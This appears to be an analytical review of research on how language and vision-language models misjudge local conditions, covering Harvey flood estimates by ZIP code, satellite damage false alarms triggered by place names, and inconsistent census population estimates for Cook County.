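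There is a good argument for setting a minimum estimate. Xiao and colleagues found that ZIP codes without local tweets or 311 calls received estimates near zero even when they had flooded. Where few people report flooding, a lack of reports is poor evidence that an area stayed dry, as the New York data on street flooding showed. Harvey's rain was also unusually widespread. According to the county's final report, as quoted by Defender Network, it "filled every channel and detention basin in every watershed in Harris County", so a ZIP code about which nothing else is known probably flooded to some extent. Across both versions, true values are available for seven cases. The lowest is 28.7%, so a minimum of 15% would not have made any of those estimates worse.

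The prompt wrongly presents this assumption as local evidence. Like the reports about the invented county, tweets about Houston in general can't distinguish a flooded ZIP code from a dry one. The rainfall condition can't either. Lindner put the four-day total at 25 inches or more across the county, so practically every ZIP code there passes the 20-inch mark.

Xiao and colleagues justified the rule to the model by describing "catastrophic uniform flooding across the metro area". The rain was widespread, but the flooding was not uniform, with true values in the seven cases ranging from 28.7% to 72.3%. Lindner estimated that nearly 70% of the county's land had been under water, but only about 10% of its structures had flooded. Local drainage also made a difference. According to Defender Network, the final report estimated that as many as 24,000 more houses might have flooded without earlier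 buyouts and improvements to several bayous.

The rule also relies on hindsight. Xiao and colleagues knew how Harvey had turned out when they wrote the prompt, but a manager on the second night of a new storm would not know whether 15% was a sensible minimum. They list what an operator would have to change for another disaster, including data sources, time windows and peak dates, but they do not list this rule. In a storm that flooded only one side of a city, the rule would make the model report flooding on the other side too. If 2% of a ZIP code's land had flooded, the model's estimate would be at least 13 percentage points too high.

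The prompt can also make the sources attached to an answer misleading. Xiao and colleagues present it as a strength of their system that emergency responders can trace each estimate to particular tweets, calls and photographs. But a responder who checks the sources for one ZIP code may find a tweet about Houston cited as support for the local figure. The designers could have kept the protection and avoided this problem by telling the model to assume at least 15% where local evidence is missing, and to state that this is an assumption.

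Both sets of instructions also describe the task as estimating damage in Harris County, although the 207 ZIP codes extend beyond it. A model that follows these instructions would probably place ZIP code 77494 in the wrong county again.

### Highway closures and an overflowing bayou

The revised version describes two new failures, both by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when its input included photographs. In ZIP code 77056, the model estimated that 70.0% of the land had flooded, but the true figure was 37.7%. It based this estimate on tweets about a street that looked like a river, a closed toll road and Buffalo Bayou far over its banks, writing that the flooding "indicates a large portion of the ZIP was affected". Xiao and colleagues explain that much of this ZIP code is a commercial district on higher ground, which the overflowing bayou did not reach.

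The model estimated that 35.0% of ZIP code 77026 was flooded, but the true figure was 72.3%. The tweets reported closures on two highways, and the model seems to have based this estimate on the length of road affected, which left out flooding in the residential streets. Its output refers to "multiple ZIP-specific tweets", although the tweets quoted in the paper name highways that pass through many ZIP codes.

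Highway closures did lead to a good estimate for ZIP code 77020. Given reports of closures at several junctions of one interstate, Google's Gemini 3 Flash estimated 70.0% against a true 70.4%. Its input also included posts about people salvaging belongings and throwing things out, which suggest that water had entered buildings. Such posts are better evidence about the streets away from the highway than another closure would be.

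In 77056 and 77026, the model extended evidence about particular spots and roads to a whole ZIP code. This inference goes from part to whole, so it is not spatial over-generalisation from a regional report, though evidence about a bayou or highway that crosses half the city is close to regional evidence. One estimate was too high and the other too low, so raising or lowering all the estimates would not correct both.

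The revised version no longer includes a failure like the one in 77494. Xiao and colleagues sort the errors into four types: underestimates from road closures, overestimates from vivid landmarks, ordinary water mistaken for a flood, and near-zero estimates where reports are scarce. They mention "regional over-generalization" only later, in a warning about misallocated resources. Its absence from the list doesn't prove that the new prompts fixed it. When designers instruct a model to treat Houston-wide tweets as local evidence, they are less likely to record the resulting over-generalization as a mistake.

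They recommend that people check estimates by hand when they are based on few pieces of evidence or when the sources disagree. The first test would have caught neither failure, because the system had retrieved 20 tweets, 20 calls, readings from three gauges and six photographs for each of the two ZIP codes. Counting only the items that describe the ZIP code itself would be more useful.

### Scores with and without tweets

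The main scores in the revised version cover the 110 ZIP codes that have photographs. Xiao and colleagues tested four models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with different sources removed. The table gives the mean absolute error of the models' flood estimates, in percentage points. The last column covers the 97 other ZIP codes, most of them on the outskirts.

| Model | Full system | No tweets | Text only | Text only, 97 other ZIP codes |
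|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.98 | 17.42 | 12.88 | 14.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.11 | 17.70 | 11.10 | 14.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19.64 | 27.10 | 22.06 | 20.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.86 | 14.68 | 17.48 | 16.87 |

Removing the tweets made every model worse, by between 4.4 and 7.5 points, even though two-fifths of the tweets named no street or neighbourhood. Some tweets may have given the model information about the ZIP code, while the rest may only have indicated that the storm was severe everywhere, which would move a low guess closer to the regional level. Removing all the tweets at once doesn't separate these effects, but removing only those that named no street or neighbourhood would.

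Photographs halved GPT-5-mini's error and made a small difference to Qwen 3.5's. The two Gemini models did as well without photographs as with them. When written captions replaced the photographs, GPT-5-mini's error was 18.41 points, slightly higher than with text alone.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the text-only system works "without degradation" on the outskirts, where people tweeted least. That holds for Qwen 3.5 and GPT-5-mini, but the error rose from 11.10 to 14.42 points for Gemini 3 Flash, the best text-only model, and by about 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

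The models also estimated the average share of building value destroyed across all buildings in a ZIP code. With all sources, the mean absolute error ranged from 10.14 to 14.47 percentage points. The county's flood statistics suggest that errors this small may have been easy to achieve. Harvey flooded 154,170 homes, equal to about 9% to 12% of the county's buildings, according to Community Impact's (2018) summary of the final report. If only flooded buildings lost value, the average loss across all buildings could not exceed 12%, even if every flooded building was a total loss. Always answering "0%" would then give an average error of at most 12 points, counting each building equally.

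That calculation has two limitations. The scores count each ZIP code equally, however many buildings it has. The damage data also contain only 72,755 records, whereas Lindner's figures imply about 1.4 million structures in the county, so the "true" averages may cover mainly damaged buildings and be much higher than averages over all structures. In either case, an error of 10 points is hard to interpret until someone reports the error of a trivial answer for comparison.

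### Where the errors cluster

An average error does not show whether a model goes wrong in scattered places or across a whole part of the city. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Moran's *I*, a measure of whether neighbouring areas have similar values. Let *d*ᵢ be the error in ZIP code *i* minus the average error, with underestimates counted as negative. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be 1 if ZIP codes *i* and *j* touch, even at a corner, and 0 otherwise. With *n* ZIP codes, and *S* for the sum of all the *w*ᵢⱼ,

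*I* = (*n*/*S*) × Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ / Σ *d*ᵢ²

The product *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ is positive if the errors for two neighbouring ZIP codes have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. For four ZIP codes in a row, *I* is 0.33 if the errors are +10, +10, −10 and −10, and −1 if they alternate between +10 and −10. If errors fall at random among 110 ZIP codes, the expected value of *I* is −0.009.

For GPT-5-mini's flood estimates, *I* was 0.175, and for Gemini 3 Flash's damage estimates it was 0.391. To see whether chance could explain such values, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the errors among the ZIP codes 999 times. The shuffled errors almost never produced values as high as the real ones (*p* = 0.003 for flooding and 0.001 for damage).

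They trace the clustered flood errors mainly to underestimates at the outer edge of the affected area, where few people tweeted. For damage, they suggest that real damage was concentrated along particular flood paths, and that tweets without a precise location tended to count as evidence for several neighbouring ZIP codes. The second cause would be a form of the labelling problem in 77494, but across a few ZIP codes instead of a county.

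Moran's *I* can't establish that cause, however. Floods follow rivers and low ground, so the true values cluster too. If a program gave every ZIP code the same estimate, its errors would cluster exactly as strongly as the flooding itself, even if every tweet were assigned to the right place. Interpreting 0.175 and 0.391 would require the same statistic for the true values. A more direct test would check whether pairs of neighbouring ZIP codes that shared more tweets also had more similar errors.

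### Comparisons that neither version makes

The two versions' scores can't show whether the new prompts reduced over-generalisation. The first version's main scores cover all 207 ZIP codes, while the revised version's cover 110. The labels on the tweets changed at the same time as the instructions, and the rule about a 15% minimum appears only in the instructions for text-only runs. The revised version also gives text-only scores for all 207 ZIP codes, but these reflect both the new instructions and the new labels. To isolate the prompt's effect, researchers would have to give the same model the same tweets about the same ZIP codes under the old and new instructions, and repeat each run several times.

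Neither version compares the system with the simplest alternative, which is to give every ZIP code the regional average. Xiao and colleagues do compare their damage errors with those of other published systems, most of which also deal with Harvey, but those systems differ in the size of the areas they assess, in whether they were trained on damage data, and in the form of their answers. The regional average matters more here because a model that had learned nothing about individual ZIP codes would give that average for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 12.98 points. If the true values typically differ from their average by 12 points, the model did no better than the average would have. If they typically differ by 25 points, the model cut the error by about half.

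The true values in the seven cases average 48.9%, and answering "48.9%" for all seven would give a mean absolute error of 15.3 points. With the full system, three of the four models had a lower error than this on the 110 ZIP codes, and the fourth had a higher one. The comparison is rough, because seven cases picked as examples can't be assumed to represent the whole set. A manager would also not know the exact regional average during a storm, but could estimate it from a few surveyed places, and statisticians have methods for combining such an estimate with scarce local data.

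## Satellite images: how a place name changes reported damage

The Houston system gave its models several kinds of evidence, so it is hard to tell which produced a given estimate. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time. They showed satellite images to 27 multimodal models (language models that also accept images) and asked whether each image showed buildings that a disaster had damaged or destroyed. They then asked again with a sentence added before the question, such as "This is a satellite image of the port of Beirut, Lebanon." The image and the question stayed the same, so any systematic change in the answers came from the added sentence.

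The sentence mentions no disaster, and the models received no news reports. Any effect of the name therefore comes from training, so these experiments measure what the models already associate with a place rather than how they misuse a regional report. Some still come close to spatial over-generalisation, because a model applies what it has learned about a town, province or country to the few streets in an image. In others, a model reports damage from a disaster that had not yet happened when the image was taken.

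### Undamaged sites inside struck places

Chen and colleagues found 137 images, taken after 27 disasters, of areas where every building was intact. Three experts checked each image, which contains at least 20 buildings. For images with map coordinates, most of the buildings lay inside the mapped boundary of the place named in the prompt. The name "Moore, Oklahoma" was therefore accurate for its images, but the tornado that hit Moore in 2013 did not damage the parts of town they show.

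Naming the place raised the false-alarm rate, the share of undamaged scenes that a model reports as damaged, by 5.6 percentage points on average.

Part of that rise may be sound reasoning, because damage can be hard to see from above and the name gives a fair starting estimate when an image is unclear. But that estimate should count for less as the local evidence improves. Chen and colleagues also ran the test with an added image of the same area before the disaster, so that a model could compare the buildings directly. Emergency mapping services usually work from such pairs. Yet with this better evidence, the effect of the name tripled to 16.9 points and appeared in all 27 models. This may be because a pair of images from a famous disaster site resembles the before-and-after pictures that news outlets publish.

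The names also differ greatly in how much land they cover, from the port of Beirut to areas as broad as the Carolinas, the Texas Gulf coast or Pakistan's Sindh province. A broad name gives very little information about any one image, so if models took the size of the area into account, broad names would change their answers less than narrow ones. Sorting the 27 disasters by the size of the named area would test directly for spatial over-generalisation, though only roughly because there are so few disasters. Loose place names can also do harm when no model is involved. Baiocchetti, Castaldo and colleagues argue in *The Adverse Impacts of Disasters In-Name-Only* that naming a disaster after a place has consequences of its own when the name does not match the area that was hit.

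### Where to send the rescue team

Chen and colleagues used the same undamaged sites in two simulated rescue decisions. The decisions cover the 21 disasters for which they had a "control", a comparable place with no well-known disaster. The control for Moore, for example, was Blue Springs, Missouri.

In one task, a model saw a single site and chose between no action, monitoring, an inspection team and a search-and-rescue team. The models sent either kind of team to undamaged sites 7.8 points more often under the struck place's name than under the control name. In the other task, a model had one rescue team and two sites, one intact and one damaged, with the struck place's name on one site and the control name on the other. The models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 points more often when that site had the struck place's name, and 26 of the 27 models showed this difference.

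Both figures compare the name of a disaster-struck place with a control name, that of a quiet place. Control names alone make models report less damage, so they may account for part of the gap. The two-site task also mislabels one site, because both lie in the same disaster area. A dispatcher who trusted the labels would have some reason to favour the place with the known disaster. But the models also had both images, one showing intact buildings and the other showing wreckage.

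### When a model guesses the country

A model can guess a location from the image, so leaving out the place name does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested this with 204 images of residential areas in 34 countries, none with visible damage. They asked each model, in separate requests, where the image probably came from and whether it showed damage. They counted a country as conflict-affected if at least 1,000 people had died there in armed conflict involving a state in any one year from 2014 to 2023.

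For images from countries outside that group, open-weight models reported damage in 19.3% of cases if they had assigned the image to a conflict-affected country, and in 6.9% if they had not. When they wrongly chose a conflict-affected country, they chose Ukraine 58% of the time, including for some images from Canada and North Korea. Inferring damage in a single image from a country's association with conflict is a large over-generalisation, even if the country is correct.

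The figures alone do not prove that the guessed country caused the damage reports, because bare ground or flat roofs might lead a model both to guess a war zone and to see damage. After adjusting for arid climate, coastline, Global South membership and whether the image's real country was conflict-affected, the odds of a damage report were still 1.73 times as high when the model guessed a conflict-affected country. Arid climate was more strongly associated with damage reports (odds ratio 3.91). The location question also asked whether a major disaster or notable event had happened at that exact spot, which may have skewed the guesses.

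Another test avoids these difficulties by keeping the image fixed and varying the country named in the prompt. When the prompt named no country, open-weight models reported damage in 12.8% of responses. The rate fell to 3.3% when the prompt named a country that was not conflict-affected, and rose to 15.0% when it named a conflict-affected country other than the true one. The name therefore affects the answer, mostly by lowering damage reports when the country is peaceful. Proprietary models, which are available only through a company's own service, followed the same pattern with smaller changes. They reported damage in 7.4% of responses without a name, 4.9% with a peaceful country and 8.2% with a conflict-affected one.

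Users may also supply a location unintentionally, because many chat services add the user's location to the request. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) found that such data led models to mention places when answering questions unrelated to geography.

### Images from before the disaster

The study's largest experiment uses 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024. In each pair, one image shows an area before the disaster, with every building intact, and the other shows damage in the same area afterwards. A model that reports damage in the earlier image has therefore made an error about time rather than place, since the disaster did later damage that area.

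Across all 27 models, naming the place raised the false-alarm rate from 7.4% to 12.6%. It also raised detection, the share of damaged scenes that the models reported as damaged, from 68.5% to 72.7%. The table gives the average percentages for the 14 open-weight and 13 proprietary models.

| Added sentence names | False alarms, open-weight | False alarms, proprietary | Detection, open-weight | Detection, proprietary |
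|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 4.6 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| The place shown | 15.0 | 9.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| The place shown and the month of the disaster | 23.5 | 19.5 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| The place of another disaster | 13.1 | 4.0 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| A control place | 2.0 | 3.0 | 48.5 | 61.0 |

The place name mostly made the models more likely to answer "yes", without making them better at telling damaged scenes from intact ones. It raised the false-alarm rate by 5.2 percentage points and the detection rate by 4.2, so it corrects more answers than it spoils only if more than 5.2/(5.2 + 4.2), or 55%, of the scenes contain damage. If missing a damaged site is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 11%. A rescue service might therefore accept the extra false alarms near the centre of a disaster, where damage is more common, but not across a whole province.

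Control names, such as Marseille or Kofu in Japan, had the opposite effect. Across all models, they lowered false alarms to 2.5%, but they also lowered detection from 68.5% to 54.5%. Chen and colleagues infer that models may overlook destruction in places without a famous disaster. But the control names gave the wrong locations for the images, so a model may have reported less damage partly because the scene did not look like Marseille. Names of places hit by other disasters were also wrong and lowered detection slightly, so the mismatch may explain some of the drop. A better test would use the true names of little-known places that have suffered damage.

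False place names also affect judgments of wealth. *UrbanFeel* (2025) describes an experiment that assigned false city names to 100 street-view images. GPT-4o rated scenes labelled Paris or Milan as markedly less wealthy than it did without a label, perhaps because ordinary streets look less wealthy than those names suggest.

### Which part of the description matters

Chen and colleagues also tested each part of a location description separately. In results pooled over three wordings of the question, the place name raised the false alarm rate by 6.5 points, and the name of the disaster raised it by 14.2. The country, the date and the map coordinates each raised it by less than 2.

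Replacing the name with coordinates would therefore avoid most of the effect, but it would probably also lose most of the useful context. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinates alone gave models too little context to classify photographs and satellite images. In *GeoArbiter* (Li, 2026), adding coordinates to satellite images improved three small models' answers about land use by at most 1.66 points, whereas adding written map records for the same spots improved them by 12 to 17 points.

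Adding the month of the disaster to the place name raised false alarms on the standard question to 21.6%. Most people would take the month in "the port of Beirut, Lebanon (August 2020)" as the date of the image, which is wrong for an image from before the explosion. A human analyst with the same label would also expect wreckage. The result shows how far an expectation can outweigh an image, but a correct date would not mislead a model in this way. Chen and colleagues used the place name with the month in most of their tests of mechanism and safeguards, so the effects in those tests are larger than the effect of a name alone.

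### Knowledge of the disaster

If the effect comes from what a model has learned about a disaster, it should be larger for disasters the model has learned more about. Chen and colleagues measured this learning in ten open-weight models without showing them any images. They tested whether a model linked a description of the disaster to the right place, whether it assigned a higher probability to a true account than to an altered one, and how many factual questions it answered correctly. Across the 43 disasters, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the effect of the name and month. Death toll (0.26) and public attention (0.33) were weaker predictors.

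Chen and colleagues also tested the models on four recent disasters, including the 2025 Eaton Fire in California, using only those that each model did not recognise. Giving open-weight models the true place and month did not increase their false-alarm rate, which went from 5.9% to 3.6%. When the researchers attached the places and months of five famous disasters to the same images, the rate rose to 23.7%. Proprietary models had lower rates, but theirs rose slightly with the true place and month, from 1.4% to 3.5%, and reached 7.3% with those of the famous disasters.

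The models can also apply this knowledge without an image. When Chen and colleagues gave only the place and month and asked what a new image would probably show, 80.3% of responses predicted damage. Adding an image of intact buildings reduced the figure to 23.9%, so the models did use the image, but not enough. When shown a plain grey rectangle, the models reported damage in 9.2% of responses if the prompt included the place and month, and in 0.8% if it didn't. Those answers present an expectation as an observation, like the invented residents' reports in the ZIP code example.

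Across 17 versions from three model families, the effect grew by 11 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. It also averaged 10.6 points in languages with large Wikipedia editions, compared with 2.1 points in languages with small ones. That fits the idea that the knowledge comes from text, although a model may simply understand the added sentence less well in Hausa or Amharic than in English.

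These are correlations, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether adding or removing knowledge changes the effect. They expect that bigger models and more training text alone will not solve the problem. Their results also show that the effect need not be large. Adding the place and month raised the false-alarm rate from 13.7% to 54.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 22.2% to 54.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.6%, though it detected only about 60% of real damage. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected about 90%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.0% to 13.1%. Such large differences between current models suggest that training choices matter as well as size.

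### How the name reaches the answer

A place name could make a model encode the image less accurately, or it could change only the judgment the model makes from that encoding. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell damaged scenes from intact ones using only a model's internal state at the point where it produces the answer. Across ten open-weight models, the classifier worked equally well with and without the place and month, scoring 0.86 in both cases on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models still encoded the damage when given the place and month, so a sharper image or a better image encoder would not be enough to remove the effect.

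The next experiment tested how information about the place and month reaches a model's answer. A language model processes a request as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues blocked attention to the place and month in the nine models where these had increased false alarms on the 137 undamaged sites. The false-alarm rate was 13.6% without the place and month and 32.8% with them. Blocking attention to them only at the answer position changed the rate by at most 1.9 percentage points. Blocking it at every position after the place and month, including the words of the question, lowered the rate to 11.3%.

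As expected, the effect vanished when access to the name was blocked at every position. Blocking the answer position alone barely reduced it, because the name changes how the model processes the question, and the answer then draws on the altered question. Blocking a few layers at a time showed that this happens mainly in the middle layers; blocking the last third made almost no difference.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied a simpler conflict between image and stored knowledge in five small models, using pictures such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, the models often answered "blue". Answers from stored knowledge depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads (the units that carry out attention), mostly in the second half of the network. Switching those heads off turned 68% to 96% of the knowledge-based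 answers into answers based on the image. The two studies would be consistent if stored knowledge first changes the question's words in the middle layers and later heads then write it into the answer, but nobody has tested this on disaster images. The studies also differ in that Lietzow and colleagues asked for stored knowledge directly, while Chen and colleagues found that it affected answers even when they asked only about the image.

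Counting only wrong answers understates how often the place and month affect the model's output. They made "yes" more probable for 80.5% of the undamaged sites, but changed the answer from "no" to "yes" for only 22.0%.

### Safeguards and their costs

Without any safeguard, the effect of naming the place and month was 14.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues tried several common safeguards against it. The table shows how much of the effect remained with each one and how detection of real damage changed, in percentage points.

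| Safeguard | Remaining effect | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the image | 3.3 | −21.3 |
| The same instruction with an "unsure" option | 3.8 | −20.0 |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 6.3 | −14.6 |
| Model lists visible damage before answering | 9.5 | −4.8 |
| Withhold damage reports with confidence below 95 | 4.0 | −20.8 |
| Keep an answer only if five samples agree | 13.0 | +0.3 |
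| Majority vote of the 27 models | 12.3 | +3.7 |
| Estimate from a damage detector in the prompt | 8.2 | −3.6 |
| True share of damaged buildings in the prompt | 6.6 | +3.8 |

The instruction to use only the image made models answer "no" more often in general, including on scenes with real damage (last column), so it worked less well than the other columns suggest. This may be partly because the instruction told models to answer "no" if the image showed no damaged buildings but did not tell them to answer "yes" if it showed some.

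Chen and colleagues tested the "unsure" option only together with that same instruction. The two rows are nearly identical, so the option seems to have added little, and its effect without the instruction is unknown.

Li found a similar problem with instructions. Li gave three small models false map records, such as a helipad that the image plainly did not show, and their accuracy fell by 13.5 to 51 points. Telling them to trust the image recovered 4 to 8 points, but two of the three then missed more features that were there. Leaving out any record that the image could confirm or refute worked much better, raising accuracy on the false-record questions above 90% for all three models. The equivalent for a place name would be to leave it out when asking what an image shows, although a model may still guess the location.

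Filtering by confidence fails because the models' stated confidence is nearly as high for false alarms as for correct detections, with medians of 85 and 90 out of 100. Withholding every damage report with a confidence below 95 left 26.2% of cases unanswered. Repeated sampling also fails, because a model biased toward a wrong answer will usually repeat it. Requiring five samples to agree left 17.3% of cases unanswered and reduced the effect only from 13.1 to 13.0 points in the 19 models that allow this kind of sampling.

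The results with damage detectors are more troubling, because a detector supplies local evidence. When Chen and colleagues added an estimate from SKAI, a program that classifies building damage, to the prompt, the effect fell to 8.2 points. They then supplied the true share of damaged buildings as if a detector had produced it. For an intact scene, this estimate was about 0.0%, yet the name and month still added 6.6 points of false alarms. With instructions to weigh the image and the estimate together, 4.2 points remained. With a warning that such tools can be unreliable and a request for the model's own judgment, 9.0 points remained. Ignoring a detector of unknown quality can be sensible, but a place name is no reason to trust it less.

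Models trained further on satellite images were not reliably better. GeoChat's false-alarm rate was 44.0 points higher with the true place and month than with a control place. This gap was about six times that of the model GeoChat was built from. TEOChat had a smaller gap than the model it was built from but detected 30 points less real damage.

One filter removes the effect by running the question with and without the place name and withholding the answer if the two responses differ. This left 16.5% of cases unanswered. Chen and colleagues count that as a drawback, and it is one for a fully automatic system. Where an analyst can review those cases, the filter is arguably the most useful of these safeguards, because it identifies exactly the cases in which the name changed the answer. It can't catch errors that occur with or without a name, such as those that come from a guessed country.

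Another approach is to keep knowledge about the place outside the model. Wongso and colleagues ask a model for probabilities based on the image alone, then multiply them by probabilities from a separate program that knows only the location:

P(label given image and location) ∝ P(label given image) × P(label given location)

Suppose the probability of damage is 20% based on the image alone and 60% based on the location alone. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "damaged" and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for "intact", so the combined probability of damage is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 27%. An analyst can see how much the location contributed and replace the 60% with a survey figure. Wongso and colleagues applied the method to species, land use and everyday photographs, so its value for damage assessment is still unknown.

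Chen and colleagues did not include human analysts in their experiments. An analyst might catch many of the false alarms, or might accept them because they know the same famous disasters. The tests covered only building damage in optical images. Most of the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more reasoning might change the results. Chen and colleagues say that systems that retrieve documents still need to be tested. The 137 undamaged sites would suit such a test. Researchers could isolate the effect of a county-wide damage report by adding one to each request and comparing the answers with those for the place name alone.

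## Cook County: one place estimated at two census levels

The name of a census unit can change a model's population estimate, much as place names changed what models reported about the same image in the satellite tests. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked three language models how many people live in parts of Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago. The models' estimates were typically 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called an area a block group than when it called the same area a census tract.

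The models were given no regional reports, so the study tests whether a model's answers agree across scales, not whether it misuses documents. The study is still relevant to spatial over-generalisation because it shows how models produce estimates for a small area when they have little information about it.

### Same flood, different boundaries

Suppose a storm hits a square district of four equal blocks, leaving the two northern blocks 80% under water and the two southern blocks dry. If an analyst divides the district into northern and southern halves, the flooding is 80% in one and zero in the other, which shows where to send boats. If the analyst divides it into eastern and western halves, the flooding is 40% in each, which is also correct but doesn't show where the boats are needed.

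Geographers call this the zoning effect, in which moving the boundaries changes the result even though the number of areas stays the same. In the scale effect, the result changes because areas are merged into larger ones or split into smaller ones. For example, merging all four blocks leaves only the 40% figure, and the contrast between north and south disappears. Together, the two effects make up the modifiable areal unit problem.

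Gehlke and Biehl described the scale effect in 1934. They found that the correlation between juvenile delinquency and monthly rents tended to grow stronger as they merged areas into larger ones. Openshaw and Taylor named the modifiable areal unit problem in 1979. Across Iowa's 99 counties, the share of Republican voters and the share of residents over 65 had a correlation of 0.35. Openshaw and Taylor obtained correlations from −0.58 to 0.93 by merging the counties into 72 zones in different ways.

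Simple averages also depend on the units used. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, Wong (2004) found that the average non-white share of the population in Washington, D.C., was 72% across census tracts but 56% across ZIP codes. The share for the whole city was 69%. The tract and ZIP code averages count each area equally, regardless of population.

Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, distinguish this problem from that of inferring individual behaviour from area totals, which arises because researchers lack detailed data. The modifiable areal unit problem remains even with data on every individual, because someone still has to choose the areas. *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework* cites a review in which only about 1% of publications using such data acknowledged the modifiable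 areal unit problem.

Counts in nested areas are an exception. The populations of a tract's block groups must add up to the tract's total, wherever the Census Bureau draws the boundaries between them. If a model's answers don't add up, the discrepancy comes from the model, not the geography. Shah and colleagues' test is based on this rule and is the kind of scale check that Subramanian and Jain's review had called for.

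### The coherence error, worked on one tract

Shah and colleagues asked about each tract and each of its block groups in separate requests. They then calculated what they call the coherence error:

coherence error = |sum of the block-group answers − tract answer| / tract answer

Census Tract 6609, in the Chicago Lawn area of Chicago, has three block groups. The table compares the Census Bureau's population figures with estimates by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7.

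| Area | Census Bureau | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block group 1 | 884 | 1,050 | 1,350 |
| Block group 2 | 2,065 | 1,057 | 1,254 |
| Block group 3 | 2,682 | 1,247 | 1,842 |
| Sum of block groups | 5,631 | 3,354 | 4,446 |
| Whole tract | 5,631 | 3,218 | 5,821 |

Grok 4.7's block-group estimates add up to 1,375 fewer people than its tract estimate, so its coherence error is 1,375/5,821, or 24%. GPT-6.1 Sol's error is 136/3,218, or 4%.

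A tester can calculate these errors without knowing the true population, because if two answers about the same people differ, at least one must be wrong. The test can't show which one, and two matching answers can both be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's two totals nearly match, but both are about 40% too low. Grok 4.7's answer for the whole tract is within 4% of the Census Bureau's figure, even though its two totals differ.

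### Thirty tracts, nine settings

The first study covered 30 Cook County tracts with 89 block groups. Shah and colleagues tested six models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for nine settings in all. In each prompt, they gave the area's type, census code and land area, a short description, and the coordinates of a point inside it. They asked for the population and the median household income, and told the model to give its best estimate and not refuse.

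Every setting failed, with median coherence errors ranging from 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort to 21.4% for the older GPT-4.1. In the worst tract for each main model, the block-group estimates added up to more than the model's own estimate for the tract, by 42% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 78% for Grok 4.7.

Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a model often gives a different number when asked the same question again. The two main models' answers for the same area differed by a median of 12.0% to 13.6% between runs. To find out how much of the coherence error this variation explained, Shah and colleagues adjusted each model's average answers so that they added up exactly, put the run-to-run variation back in and measured the error again. Over 1,000 simulations, variation alone typically produced an error of 3.4% to 7.7%, depending on the setting. For the two main models, every simulation produced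 a smaller error than the real answers did.

Raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high made its answers more consistent between runs but no more coherent with each other. The difference between runs on the same tract fell from 12.0% to 8.5%, while the coherence error went from 12.0% to 13.4%. A user who repeats a question and gets similar numbers therefore can't conclude that they fit the model's other answers.

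Median incomes can't be summed across areas as populations can, so Shah and colleagues compared rankings. They listed each main model's ten poorest tracts twice, once from its tract answers and once from its block-group answers. Nine of the ten tracts were on both lists, whereas the Census Bureau's figures gave identical lists. Ordinary inaccuracy affected these lists more than scale did, since each model's list from its tract answers included only seven of the ten tracts that were actually poorest.

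### The same ground under two labels

For the second study, Shah and colleagues wrote down their predictions, tests and exclusion rules before querying any model. They asked three OpenAI models about 300 Cook County tracts and their 964 block groups, and compared the answers with the 2020 Census counts of people and housing units. The median coherence error was 16.0% to 28.6%, while run-to-run variation alone would rarely have produced more than 6.0% to 11.2%.

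The direction of the mismatch depended on how many block groups a tract had. The table shows the median amount by which the block-group answers for population fell below (−) or exceeded (+) the tract answer.

| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
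| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

The first row covers the 60 tracts that contain a single block group, so the tract and the block group have the same land and residents. The two prompts gave the same coordinates and land area, and differed only in the type of area, the census code and the description. Each tract is compared with just one block group, so the gap between the estimates can't come from errors that accumulate over several block groups.

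These areas had a median population of 1,526. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came close to the true counts when the prompt used the word "tract". When it used "block group", their median answers were 1,228 and 1,220, almost exactly the median for all block groups in the county, 1,218. By contrast, GPT-5.4's block-group answers were close to the true counts, but its tract answers were typically more than 50% too high.

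A model that had memorised a place's published count would have given the same figure at both census levels. All three models reproduced Cook County's exact 2020 population in every run, but at most 3 of about 890 tract answers per model matched the published count, and at most 14 of about 2,880 block group answers did. The models had evidently memorised the county's population and were estimating those of the tracts and block groups.

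The evidence for this effect comes from three models by one company and from one American county. In the first study, other companies' models also gave inconsistent answers, but that study included no tracts with a single block group.

### Why answers drift towards a typical size

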